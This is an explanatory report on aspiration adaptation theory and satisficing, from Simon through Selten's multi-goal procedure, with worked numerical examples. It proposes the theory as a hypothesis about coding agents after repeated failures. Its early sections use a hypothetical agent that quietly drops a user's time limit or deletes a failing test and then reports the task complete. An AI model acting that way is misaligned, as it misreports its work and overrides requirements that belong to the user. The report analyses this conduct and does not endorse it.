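# Aspiration adaptation theory and its predictions for coding agents after repeated failure

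## Satisficing, aspiration levels and how a coding agent works

Aspiration adaptation theory models how people and firms decide when they have several goals and no formula for weighing one against another. The decision maker sets a target for each goal, looks for a plan that meets every target, and lowers a target by a step if no plan does. The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published the theory in 1962, building on the work of the American social scientist Herbert Simon. It might also describe coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software on request.

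Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates out of a log file. The repaired function must pass all 40 of the project's tests, keep its public interface (the name and inputs that other programs rely on), and process a sample file within two seconds. The agent's first version is correct but takes nine seconds. Its second is fast but breaks six tests. The next three also fail. The sixth passes every test and keeps the interface but takes 3.1 seconds, and the agent submits it with a message that the work is complete.

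An agent might give way like this after two failures, or five, or twenty. This one relaxed the time limit, but it could have kept the limit and let a few tests fail. It stopped at 3.1 seconds, although it had had a nine-second version since the first attempt. Selten's theory describes when human decision makers give way, on which requirement, and by how much, which is the reason for trying it on agents.

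### Maximizing and satisficing

Maximizing means choosing the best of all the available options. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes an alternative, using the example of a man selling his house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Suppose that three buyers come a week apart and offer $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000. A maximizer who could compare all three offers would take the $25,000. Simon's seller turns down the $14,000 and accepts the $16,000, so he never meets the third buyer. His aspiration level, the lowest value he counts as satisfactory, is $15,000. Searching until an option meets the aspiration level, and then taking it, is called satisficing.

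Simon had two replies to the obvious objection that anybody would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. First, a seller often has to answer each offer for a house before he hears the next, so he can't compare them side by side. Second, money above a certain point may add little to his satisfaction, in which case sorting prices into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" comes close to his real preferences.

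These replies reflect a more general objection that maximizing requires too much. The maximizer has to know the options and what each would lead to (or at least the probabilities), and has to rank all the outcomes consistently. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He tried satisficing on a middle-game chess position, from which he roughly estimated that eight moves by each side give 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100.

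Whether satisficing is a good idea depends on the problem. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and found two fairly separate literatures. When the decision maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. When nobody can foresee all the outcomes, or the computation is too large to finish, satisficing can do very well. Repairing software looks mostly like the second kind of problem, since no one can list and compare every possible edit to a program. So satisficing is not a fault in a coding agent. An agent that stops at the first version that meets all the user's conditions is satisficing, and it has done what the user asked. In the date-reading case, the agent went wrong by stopping at a version that didn't meet those conditions.

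That case also has several goals where the house sale had one. Simon allowed for this. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, and have no common unit for them. The aspiration level is then a list of one target per goal, *k* = (*k*₁, …, *k*ₙ). If *V*ᵢ(*s*) stands for what an outcome *s* yields on goal *i*, the outcome is satisfactory only when

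*V*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*.

No amount of prestige makes up for a salary below its target. Similarly, a version of the date function that takes 3.1 seconds is unsatisfactory however many tests it passes, because its running time is above the target. Simon compared this with a distinction from linear programming, a branch of applied mathematics, between checking that a plan satisfies a given set of inequalities and finding the plan that scores highest among those that do. The user in the example has set a problem of the first kind, since they didn't ask for the fastest possible function.

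Aspiration levels can also move, and Simon expected them to fall when search goes badly.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of a level of aspiration predates Simon's article and comes from experimental psychology. Ricciuti (1950), in *The Development of Group Measures of Level of Aspiration Behavior*, traces the field to work in Germany in 1931 by Hoppe and Dembo, two students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, which Jerome Frank followed up in America in 1935. Dembo's word was *Anspruchsniveau*, according to Artinger and colleagues. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* documents how widely the procedures varied. People said how well they expected to do at a task, or picked how hard a task to attempt, and the experimenter might then give them their real score, an invented one or none. By 1944 Lewin and his colleagues had a model in which the next aspiration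 depends on the previous one and on the gap between it and actual performance. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* later tested that model on field data from a company. Simon introduced the idea to the theory of economic choice in 1955. His approach is usually called "bounded rationality", meaning rational behaviour within the limits of what a decision maker can know and compute. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, point out that the phrase first appears in his work in 1957. Sauermann and Selten's 1962 paper was in German. The University of Bonn's list of Selten's publications gives its title, which translates as "aspiration adaptation theory of the firm". The first English version was a discussion paper, Selten (1996), *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, which put the theory more formally. The version in the *Journal of Mathematical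 Psychology* followed in 1998, according to Academia Europaea's list.

### The coding agent's loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that surrounds it. The language model is a program trained on a large amount of text, including code, to produce more text. It can't open a file or run a test by itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

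To change the date function, the model typically reads the user's request, calls for a search of the project's files and reads the ones that seem relevant. It edits the function, runs the tests and reads the results. If six tests fail, it reads their names and error messages and edits again. This repeats until the model writes a closing report to the user instead of making another tool call, or until the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Unless a limit stops the run, the model's own output ends it, and that output reflects some standard for "finished", which may not match the user's.

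A real run shows the same pattern, though less neatly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to make the method `QuerySet.none()` return an empty result when called on combined database queries. Claude Code had a second agent take a first look at the code, read more of it, applied a patch (a set of edits), and checked the patch with its own tests and the project's. The patch was good, but along the way the agent launched one test incorrectly eight times, without changing the patch in between, and got the same module error each time.

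Those eight errors came from the way the agent started the test and gave no information about the patch. Any theory about what happens after repeated failure needs to distinguish a failed test run from a failed attempt at the task, because counting error messages would greatly overstate how often this agent failed. Hu and colleagues deal with a related problem by dividing each run into the stretches between one patch and the next, reasoning that a rerun gives the agent new information only if the code has changed. Counting failures by patch seems sounder here too.

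An agent's transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one task. Hu and colleagues, who use the term "trajectory", analysed 1,200 transcripts. The average length ranged from about 30 steps to about 78 across the four combinations of agent and model in their study. A person who gives up on a job rarely leaves such a full record of what came before.

### Relaxing, failing and misreading

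Three more terms are needed to describe what happened to the two-second limit. Their working definitions are this report's own and do not come from Simon or Selten.

A stated requirement is a condition that the user's request sets for the coding agent's work. The date-reading request had three. The working standard is the set of conditions the agent actually treats as sufficient to call the work done. It plays the same role as the aspiration level of Simon's house seller, and an observer has to infer it from what the agent does and what it reports at the end. A relaxation is a step at which the working standard falls below a stated requirement that the agent had been trying to meet.

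Suppose the transcript shows the agent timing each version, rewriting the slow part twice, and writing after the third version that it must get below two seconds. After the fifth, it relaxes this aspiration level, writing that a few seconds should be fine for this purpose. It then delivers a version that takes 3.1 seconds and calls the job complete.

Now suppose the same agent works on the same limit until its budget runs out, and reports in its last message that its best time so far is 3.1 seconds and the task is unfinished. The user receives identical code, but the agent never changed its working standard. It tried to meet the requirement and failed, so there is no fall in standards for a theory to explain.

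Or suppose that the agent misread the request, assumed from the beginning that the two-second requirement applied to a smaller file, and never timed the function on the sample the user meant. The code is again the same, and again the agent's working standard didn't fall, because it was below the stated requirement from the first step. The number of attempts wouldn't have changed that standard, whereas a relaxation ought to depend on how the earlier attempts went.

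A relaxation counts whether or not the agent discloses it. An agent that writes "done; note that it takes 3.1 seconds" has relaxed the requirement openly, and one that leaves the figure out has relaxed it silently. An agent that deletes a test it couldn't get to pass and then reports that all tests pass has also relaxed a requirement, even though its report is literally true, because the user had all 40 tests in mind. But if the user writes halfway through that three and a half seconds would do, the user has changed the requirement, so the agent hasn't relaxed it.

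Some transcripts will also leave the question open, for instance when an agent mentions the time limit once at the start and never again. The agent may have decided to drop the limit or lost track of it, and readers can't tell which from the finished code.

### A theory made for people and firms

Simon and Selten both wrote about people and organisations. In his lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) explained the theory with a firm that wants both profit and market share, and compared the set-up of one of his experiments to top management asking its departments what they can achieve. At the end of his 1955 article, Simon suggested that a survey of possible definitions of rationality might give directions for the design of computing equipment, but he was thinking of machines built to satisfice. A present-day coding agent gets its habits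 from training, on human writing among other things and often on rewards for completed tasks. That training could have produced something like an aspiration level, or something quite different that only looks like one from outside. Applying the theory to trained models is therefore a hypothesis, and the predictions for coding agents are derived here rather than taken from established results.

The theory fits a coding agent imperfectly in at least two ways. First, the house seller gives up his own money when he lowers his price, whereas the coding agent lowers a target that belongs to the user, who may not have agreed to the change. Second, Selten assumes that a decision maker can find out whether a given set of targets is achievable, and in his experiments a computer gave participants this information correctly. A coding agent learns only that a particular patch failed. After five failed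 patches, the two-second target may be impossible or the sixth patch may meet it, and the agent can't determine which from the test output.

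## How one standard falls after failed search

When search keeps failing, a decision maker can lower its aspiration level or look at options it hasn't considered. Simon described both responses in 1955 but gave no formula for either. Later researchers wrote formulas for managers, shoppers and learning programs, and some compared them with targets that people had set. A formula that gives the size and timing of the fall can be proved wrong, whereas almost any behaviour fits the general claim that standards fall after failure. These formulas deal with one target at a time. A decision maker with several goals must also choose which target to lower, and Selten's procedure covers that choice.

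### Simon's argument for falling standards

Simon's satisficer looks for an action that can lead only to satisfactory outcomes. A chess player, for example, finds a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and checks the opponent's possible replies. If a reply spoils the win, he drops the move and tries another.

Several moves may pass this test, or none may. A player who sees a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move also mates. Simon conceded that the player's choice among such moves is hard to predict, since no theory gives the order in which the player examines them. The house seller's choice is easier to predict because he doesn't control the order in which buyers arrive.

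Simon proposed what he called a "vague principle" for the case where no option is satisfactory. A person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Suppose the seller wants $15,000 for his house, but no buyer will offer more than $14,500. If he holds to his price, he never sells. If he lowers it by $200 every week, after three weeks he will accept $14,400, so an offer of $14,500 is now satisfactory even though the buyers haven't changed. This is why Simon wrote that such changes "tend to guarantee" that a satisfactory option exists. Raising the aspiration level helps when there are too many satisfactory options. If a dozen buyers would pay more than $15,000, a higher price rules out most of them and leaves the seller with close to one acceptable offer.

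The guarantee depends on how the level falls. Suppose the seller takes off $200 in the first week, $100 in the second, $50 in the third, and keeps halving the reduction. His reductions never add up to more than $400, so his price never drops below $14,600 and he still doesn't sell. Simon didn't specify how far or how fast the level falls. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a search by the cost of better information or by the size of the computation, and he noted that the level at any time depends on earlier levels and earlier results. He also thought upward and downward adjustments probably differ. Even in his appendix, the seller starts high and adjusts his price only "gradually and approximately" as he watches the offers.

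It is also unclear when the aspiration level changes. Simon introduced the principle for a series of separate choices, such as successive house sales, but his description of a person exploring alternatives also fits a single search. A coding agent's repeated failures usually happen within one task. Most of the evidence from firms concerns targets that managers set once per planning period, so it applies less directly to agents than evidence about people in the middle of a search.

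### Widening the search

Failure doesn't have to lower the standard. Simon distinguished the available options from the smaller set that a decision maker considers. He pointed out that failure within the smaller set may lead to a search for options to add to it. If satisfactory options are easy to find, the set narrows again.

Simon had only anecdotal evidence for this. He gave students and friends a business problem about a hot-dog stand, in which one alternative could bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They were very reluctant to keep to the given alternatives and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. Simon called this "crude empiricism" and gave no numbers.

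After failure, some decision makers may mostly widen their search, and others may mostly lower their standard. Simon called a decision maker more persistent the more it relies on widening relative to lowering. In the date-reading example, an agent that can't make its own code fast enough might widen its search by looking for a faster date library already installed in the project, or lower its standard by accepting 3.1 seconds.

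Persistence in this sense differs from the number of attempts. An agent that tries twenty small variations on one idea and then gives up the time limit is less persistent than one that tries four different ideas and keeps the limit. The eight identical test errors in the Django run wouldn't count as persistence either, because the agent added no new option between them.

A decision maker that could measure both its results and its search costs in money could calculate the best amount of persistence, but Simon thought that people generally don't know those costs.

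### How far and how fast

The simplest formula for the fall moves the target by a fixed share of the shortfall:

*A*(*t*+1) = *A*(*t*) + *a*(*P*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)).

Here *A* is the target, *P* is the result, and *a* is a speed between 0 and 1. At a speed of 0 the target never moves, and at a speed of 1 it moves to the latest result. Suppose the target is 100, every attempt scores 60, and the speed is 0.3. The first shortfall is 40, so the target falls by 12 to 88. The second shortfall is 28, so the target falls to 79.6. It falls to 73.7 after the third failure and 64.7 after the sixth.

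After *n* failures the remaining gap is 40 × 0.7ⁿ, which halves about every two failures but never reaches zero. The seller with the shrinking reductions has the same problem. If 60 is the best possible result, the target keeps getting closer to 60 but stays above it, so 60 never becomes satisfactory. The proportional rule therefore can't end the search without an addition, such as rounding the target or treating 60.4 as 60.

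A worse result can also end the search by making a previously rejected result acceptable. Suppose the seventh attempt scores only 40. The target drops from 64.7 to 57.3, so an earlier result of 60 becomes good enough if it is still available.

Whether this happens depends on which result enters the formula. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) studies the most that a shopper will pay for an item. Raising this limit is equivalent to lowering an aspiration level, since paying more means accepting less. In one example, a shopper willing to pay 600 euros for a refrigerator finds it for 800 euros and raises her limit to 700. She then finds it for 1,000 euros and raises her limit to 750. Both times she moves halfway towards 800 euros, the lowest price she knows. If she had moved halfway towards the latest price, as in a model by Butler and Loomes that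 van Baal discusses, her limit would have risen to 850 after the second shop.

van Baal tested the lowest-price rule in an online experiment with more than 400 people from the general population and reports that it explained the changes in their limits well. This is the evidence closest to the coding agent's situation, because the limits moved during a single search. If the same holds for other kinds of target, a seventh attempt that scores 40 should make no difference beyond that of one more failure. The target would go on falling towards the best result so far, from 64.7 to 63.3.

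The target can also fall by a fixed amount after a set number of failures. Suppose the decision maker starts with a target of 100 and takes 10 off after every third failure. The target drops to 90 at the third failure and 80 at the sixth, and reaches 60 at the twelfth. If every attempt scores 60, that result is now satisfactory and the search ends. The size of each miss doesn't affect the fixed-step target, but the proportional target falls faster when results are worse. If every attempt scored 20 instead of 60, the fixed-step target would still be 90 after three failures, whereas the proportional target would already have fallen to 47.4.

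Using different speeds for downward and upward moves adds the asymmetry that Simon expected. Suppose that results alternate between 60 and 100. With a speed of 0.3 in both directions, the target settles into a cycle around 80, the average result. If the downward speed is 0.3 and the upward speed is only 0.1, it settles around 69. Over time, a decision maker that lowers its standards faster than it raises them becomes satisfied with less than it achieves on average.

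Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated managers who could both lower their targets and widen their search. Each firm had four managers, and each manager made three of the firm's twelve yes-or-no decisions. A manager's target was a certain improvement on current performance, and it followed the proportional rule at a speed of 0.5. Managers could at first examine up to two alternatives per period. This limit rose by one whenever a manager reached it without finding a satisfactory alternative, and fell when a manager found one sooner.

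The two responses didn't always steady the search. As the managers' decisions affected one another more, targets swung up and down, sometimes below zero, and the managers searched intensively. A manager with a target below zero will accept a change that is expected to make performance worse. Under Wall's rule, the target follows past changes in performance, so a run of declines makes a further decline acceptable. Simon's principle was supposed to make satisfactory options available, but here an option can count as satisfactory even if it makes performance worse.

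### Adding other firms' results

Richard Cyert and James March, two American organisation theorists, gave the target a third reference point in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. A firm looks at its own previous target, its own result and the results of comparable firms:

*A*(*t*) = *a*₁*A*(*t*−1) + *a*₂*P*(*t*−1) + *a*₃*C*(*t*−1).

*C* is the performance of the comparable firms, and the three weights add to 1. If the weight on comparable firms is zero, the formula becomes the proportional rule, with *a*₂ as the speed.

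Comparison with peers can keep a firm's target above what the firm achieves. Suppose again that the target starts at 100 and the firm's result stays at 60, while comparable firms achieve 90. With weights of 0.7 on the old target, 0.2 on the firm's own result and 0.1 on its peers' result, the target falls to 91, then 84.7, then 80.3. It eventually levels off at 70, so the firm misses its target in every period.

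| Failures so far | Proportional rule, speed 0.3 | Minus 10 after every third failure | Cyert and March, peers at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 100 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 73.7 | 90 | 80.3 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 80 | 73.5 |
| 9 | 61.6 | 70 | 71.2 |
| 12 | 60.6 | 60 | 70.4 |

All three columns start from a target of 100, with every result at 60. The speeds, weights and step size are illustrative, and different values would change how the columns rank, so the shape of each decline is more informative. The proportional and Cyert-March targets fall most at the first failure and less each time after, while the fixed-step target stays at 100 at first and then falls by equal amounts.

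### Estimates from real and simulated firms

Researchers can seldom observe a firm's targets, so most studies infer them from past performance, which assumes the rule that needs testing. In *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, Luo and Shinkle (2024) could list only eight published studies that had measured targets directly. They omit an early laboratory study, Lant's *Aspiration Level Adaptation* (1992), so there are at least nine, but that is still little direct evidence.

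Lant observed groups who played the top management of simulated firms. She compared an "attainment discrepancy" model with models derived from theories of rational and adaptive expectations. The attainment discrepancy model is the one that Lewin and his colleagues had by 1944. Its last term is the gap between result and target:

*A*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A*(*t*−1) + *b*₂(*P*(*t*−1) − *A*(*t*−1)).

With *b*₀ = 0 and *b*₁ = 1, this is the proportional rule. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* counts Lant's findings as support for the attainment discrepancy model and reports the same pattern in field data. Both the previous target and the gap had significant positive effects on the new target, so of two otherwise similar units, the one that missed its target by more got a lower target next time.

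The field study also included the difference between a unit's performance and that of comparable units, and found that it had a negative effect on the unit's target. This is consistent with the positive weight Cyert and March gave to peer performance, because better results among peers reduce the difference and so raise the target.

Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, tested the Cyert and March rule directly. Teams of three to five MBA students at two American universities ran simulated battery manufacturers for up to eight "years", setting a sales target each year. The sample covered 336 firms and 1,457 firm-years. Low targets limited a team's research budget, which couldn't exceed 3% of the target, but teams also had a strong reason not to aim too high, because one very large miss or several small ones put a firm out of business.

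The estimated weight on the previous target was −0.213 (standard error 0.059). The weight on last year's sales was 1.313 (0.509), and the weight on the comparison with the industry was −0.320 (0.444), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The weights added up to 0.78, and a statistical test rejected a sum of 1. The manuscript gives the p-value for last year's sales as 0.10 in the text and 0.010 in the results table. The coefficient and its standard error are consistent with the table's p-value.

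A negative weight on the previous target means that, of two teams with the same sales, the one that had aimed higher set the lower new target. Sinha and colleagues suggest that teams reacted against over-ambitious targets because the simulation's penalties for missing them were so severe. The average target in their data was indeed 21.9 million, slightly below the previous year's average sales of 22.9 million.

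Much of the difference between this result and the one from the financial services firm, where the previous target had a positive effect, comes from how the two studies write their equations. Adding −0.213 times the old target to 1.313 times the result is the same as adding 1.10 times the old target to 1.313 times the gap (the result minus the old target). In the second form, both weights are positive, as in the field study.

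The effects still differ in size. According to Sinha and colleagues, earlier targets had the most influence in the financial services firm, whose data came from the branches of a large bank. In the battery simulation, recent sales had the most influence. The weight of 1.313 on the gap is also too large for the simple proportional rule, in which a target can move by at most the whole shortfall. Teams that would lose their firm if they missed again may well have overreacted to each miss.

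The weight on other firms is the least reliable number in the study. The students competed against the simulation, not one another, and saw no sales figures for individual competitors. Sinha and colleagues therefore calculated the comparison by multiplying the firm's own sales by the growth of the market. The comparison and the firm's own sales must then move closely together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. The two estimates, 1.313 and −0.320, both have large standard errors and add up to almost exactly 1, which fits this explanation. The data probably show that last year's sales mattered in some form and provide little evidence about imitation.

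The rival model that fitted best has the same problem, because its "social" target also includes the firm's own sales. The estimated weight on that target was 0.841, while the weight on the separate "self" target was indistinguishable from zero. This model explained 79.4% of the variation, only slightly more than the Cyert and March model's 79.0%. The only model that did clearly worse, at 68.9%, assumes that firms below the industry's growth rate aim for that rate and firms above it aim for 5% more than their own last result.

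Sinha and colleagues also found the asymmetry that Simon allowed for, but it was small in this setting. In a model that combines a firm's past results and the industry comparison into one reference point, the weight on that reference point was 0.846 when performance was below it and 0.037 higher when performance was above it.

Firms may give different weights to the three reference points: their own old targets, their recent results, and other firms. Luo and Shinkle studied sales targets in the pay plans of American public companies between 2006 and 2016. Companies in fast-changing industries gave more weight to their recent results and to other firms, and less to their own old targets. Companies in complex environments gave more weight to recent results and less to the other two. Companies gave less weight to recent results where growth was plentiful. An adaptation speed estimated in one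 setting is therefore a poor guide to the speed in another.

Even a good description of how managers set targets would not show that they set them well. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, cite earlier work in which the best aspiration level for long-run performance was lower in more turbulent environments.

### When the target stays out of reach

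A target may also fail to fall at all, perhaps because somebody else has set it. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, modelled this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A program chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the program doesn't know. Their program gives every option the value

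share of past tries × (average payout so far − target)

and picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose one option succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and the target is 0.6. The better option exceeds the target, and its value grows as the program tries it more often, so the program keeps choosing it. If the target is 0.8 instead, the options fall short by 0.1 and 0.3, and each further try makes an option's shortfall count for more. After using the better option for a while, the program switches to the worse one because it has tried that one less.

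The program never stops switching between the two options. In the long run, each option's share of the tries multiplied by its shortfall from the target is the same, so here the better option gets three quarters of the tries and the worse one gets a quarter. With a target of 1.0, the worse option would get three eighths. An unreachable target therefore lowers the average result even long after the program has identified the better option, and a higher target lowers it further.

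Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose payout probabilities were random. They measured regret, the total expected payout a program loses by not always choosing the best option. Regret kept rising in a straight line when the target was fixed at 1.0, but stayed low when the target was halfway between the best and second-best options, a level only the best option can meet.

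The program can also lower its target, using a rule unlike any of those for firms. It sets the target a little above the average reward of the best option so far, and the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates that the other options are worse. With observed averages of 0.7 and 0.5, ten tries of the worse option lower a target of 1.0 to about 0.84, and forty tries lower it to about 0.71. The reduction doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall from the original target or on the number of failures.

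Lowering the target in this way reduced regret compared with holding it at 1.0. The support comes only from simulations, since the proof that regret stays finite covers only a fixed target between the two best options. Simon's reason for lowering a standard was that it made it possible to stop with something satisfactory. The simulations give another reason, because this program never stops but wastes fewer tries on inferior options when its target is lower.

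The formula can also make an abandoned option look better over time. It ranks the options exactly as if the program estimated each payout by mixing the target with the observed average, giving the target more weight when an option has a smaller share of the tries. In one simulation, the target was 0.6 and the two options paid out 20% and 80% of the time. After the program stopped using the poor option, its estimate for that option rose back towards 0.6, although it had kept all the data. Under an unreachable target, old failures would look promising again in the same way.

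In laboratory experiments with bandit problems, *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* found that people with a high aspiration level stayed more with options they already knew than people with a moderate one, and explored more narrowly when they did explore. People therefore don't seem to respond to a high target with the restless switching seen in the simulations of Shinriki and colleagues. A high level isn't necessarily unreachable, so this doesn't refute their model. But the switching in their simulations comes from a formula that favours rarely tried options whenever every option falls short. A decision maker without that preference could keep repeating what it already knows when facing the same unreachable target.

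## Selten's procedure for several goals

A rule like Cyert and March's gives the size of the fall in a single target. A firm that wants both profit and market share must also decide which target to lower when no plan meets both. In Selten's theory, the decision maker follows a fixed procedure, lowering one target at a time until some plan meets them all, and then raising targets again for as long as possible.

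### Goals without a common unit

Goal variables are the things the decision maker wants. More of one is better if the others stay the same, but the decision maker has no formula for weighing a loss on one against a gain on another. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) suggests that the problem may be too complex for anyone to write such a formula, or that the decision maker may lack the resources to work it out. An extreme example of such a trade-off is an offer of 10,000 euros for the last month of your life.

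In his 2011 lecture, Selten argued that people can't meet the standards of consistency that the usual theory of rational choice requires. Checking a set of preference or probability judgements for consistency is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of judgements grows. But this result concerns the hardest cases of large problems, and a manager with two goals can still decide that one point of market share is worth two million euros of profit. Aspiration adaptation theory is for decision makers who haven't settled on an exchange rate like this, and we have to observe a particular firm or person to find out whether they have.

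The decision maker sets instrument variables directly but can only influence goal variables. A firm, for example, chooses its price and advertising budget, which affect its profit and market share. A plan gives a value to every instrument variable. Selten pointed out that in many firms, top managers decide what profit and sales should be, and managers below them choose prices to achieve this.

The goal variables can differ from what the decision maker ultimately cares about. In one of Selten's experiments, participants ran a firm for fifty periods and earned money according to its total profit, which they could not calculate in advance. They chose goal variables they could observe at the end of each period and that seemed important for long-run success. A firm that watched only its current profit could raise it by neglecting quality, but would lose customers later. Adding quality as a second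 goal variable protects against this.

### Scales, the grid and the feasible set

Each goal variable has an aspiration scale, an ordered set of separate values that its target can take. The target for one goal variable is called a partial aspiration level. An aspiration level lists one target for each goal, and all the possible aspiration levels form a grid. With five values per goal, two goals give a grid of 25 aspiration levels, and five goals give 3,125.

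An aspiration level is feasible if at least one available plan meets the target on every goal at once, which is Simon's test for a satisfactory outcome. Lowering a target never makes a feasible level infeasible, because any plan that met the higher target also meets the lower one. The decision maker doesn't know at first which levels are feasible, but it can check any single level.

The spacing of the scale affects how much a decision maker concedes. Suppose a firm's profit target is 150 and the most it can earn is 93. On a scale with steps of 10, the target falls to 90 after six steps. On a scale with steps of 50, it falls to 50 after two steps and stays there, because the next step up, 100, is infeasible. The theory takes the scale as given, so we can't predict how far a target will fall without first finding out what the scale is.

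Selten's decision maker lowers its aspirations in whole steps, so it reaches a feasible level if there is one on its path, rather than approaching it endlessly as under the proportional rule.

### The procedure step by step

The decision maker also needs an urgency order, which ranks the goal variables by which target to try to raise first, and a retreat variable, the goal variable whose target it lowers when the current aspiration level is infeasible. Selten calls the retreat variable the *Verzichtvariable*, roughly "the variable to do without", in the German lecture slides *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*.

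1. Start from an aspiration level, for example the one left over from the last period.
2. Check whether it is feasible. If it is, go to step 4.
3. Lower the target on the retreat variable by one step and return to step 2.
4. Try to raise the target on the most urgent goal variable by one step. If the new level is infeasible, put that target back and try the next goal variable in the urgency order.
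5. If a target has gone up, repeat step 4 from the new aspiration level, starting again with the most urgent goal variable.
6. If no target can go up, stop and carry out a plan that meets the current aspiration level.

Several plans may meet the final aspiration level. The theory doesn't specify which one to choose, and the flow chart on Selten's slides includes random choice as an option.

Each adjustment changes exactly one target, so the procedure never lowers two targets at once or raises one in exchange for lowering another. According to the slides, this leads to three predictions. If the aspiration level is infeasible, exactly one target goes down. If it is feasible and improvable, exactly one target goes up. If it is feasible but not improvable, the decision maker carries out its plan and moves on to the next period. *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment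 Is Limited*, by Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, studied how people made such decisions in a simulated monopoly market.

The procedure needs few checks, which supports Selten's claim that human beings can carry it out. With five goals and five values on each scale, the decision maker can lower its targets at most 20 times before they all reach the bottom, and can raise them at most 20 times. An attempted increase can fail only once for each goal, because raising the other targets afterwards can't make it feasible. Including the first check, a decision maker that remembers earlier results needs at most 46 checks, although the grid has 3,125 levels.

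When the procedure ends, no target can feasibly go up unless another goes down, because otherwise the decision maker could still raise it by a step. Selten compared the set of such points to an efficiency frontier. The frontier may contain many points, and the decision maker accepts the first one it reaches. Someone with a formula for weighing the goals would go on to compare that point with the others.

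### A worked example

Suppose a firm has two goals, profit and market share, each on a scale from 0 to 4. An aspiration level is a pair (profit, market share). It is feasible if profit is at most 2 and market share at most 3, or if profit is at most 3 and market share at most 1. So 14 of the 25 levels are feasible.

| Market share target | Profit 0 | Profit 1 | Profit 2 | Profit 3 | Profit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
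| 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only two of the feasible levels aren't improvable: (2, 3) and (3, 1). The procedure must end at one of them.

The firm starts at (4, 3), where market share is the retreat variable. Afterwards, the retreat variable is profit, which also comes first in the urgency order.

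| Check | Aspiration level | Feasible? | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | no | lower market share |
| 2 | (4, 2) | no | lower profit |
| 3 | (3, 2) | no | lower profit |
| 4 | (2, 2) | yes | raise market share, since (3, 2) has already failed |
| 5 | (2, 3) | yes | try market share again, since (3, 3) must fail too |
| 6 | (2, 4) | no | stop at (2, 3) |

The first concession turned out to be unnecessary. The firm lowered its market share target from 3 to 2 and then raised it back to 3, and only its profit target ended lower than it began. Someone who saw only the first and last aspiration levels would conclude that the firm had never lowered its market share target.

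Suppose the firm now starts at (3, 3), which is also infeasible. If market share is the retreat variable throughout, the firm goes to (3, 2) and then stops at (3, 1), giving up two steps of market share. If profit is the retreat variable, the firm stops at (2, 3), giving up one step of profit. The urgency order doesn't affect either result, because the firm can't raise either target from where it stops.

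The urgency order matters when the firm starts from a feasible level with room to improve on both goals. From (2, 1), a firm that tries to raise profit first reaches (3, 1) and stops, while one that tries to raise market share first goes to (2, 2) and then (2, 3).

A firm that has stopped at (3, 1) won't move to (2, 3), even if its managers would prefer that result on reflection. It would have to give up one step of profit to gain two steps of market share, which the procedure doesn't allow.

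### Which target gives way

The urgency order ranks targets for raising, and the retreat variable is a separate assumption about lowering, so the theory doesn't imply that the least urgent target falls first. A decision maker could have good reasons for treating the two differently. Suppose that a firm must earn a certain profit to keep up its loan payments. Falling a step below that profit would be disastrous, while rising a step above it would help only a little. Market share might then be both the first target the firm tries to raise and the first it lowers.

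An example in Rosenfeld and Kraus also goes against the assumption that a decision maker will sacrifice its least urgent goal. A company wants to charge a high price and offer high quality, and price is its most urgent goal. When it can't have both, it may lower its target price and raise quality instead. The assumption is therefore a hypothesis added to Selten's theory, and it needs its own evidence.

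The retreat variable can probably also differ from one aspiration level to another, as it did in the path from (4, 3). Rosenfeld and Kraus call the urgency order and the retreat variable together "local procedural preferences", and they describe the retreat variable as the target to lower if the *current* aspiration level is infeasible. The published text of Selten's lecture is garbled at this point, but he appears to have said that every aspiration level has a retreat variable.

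A single retreat variable for the whole grid would also get the firm stuck. If market share were the retreat variable everywhere, a firm starting at (4, 3) would go down to (4, 0), which is still infeasible because no plan yields a profit of 4. The firm could not lower its market share target any further, so another goal has to become the retreat variable at (4, 0) or earlier.

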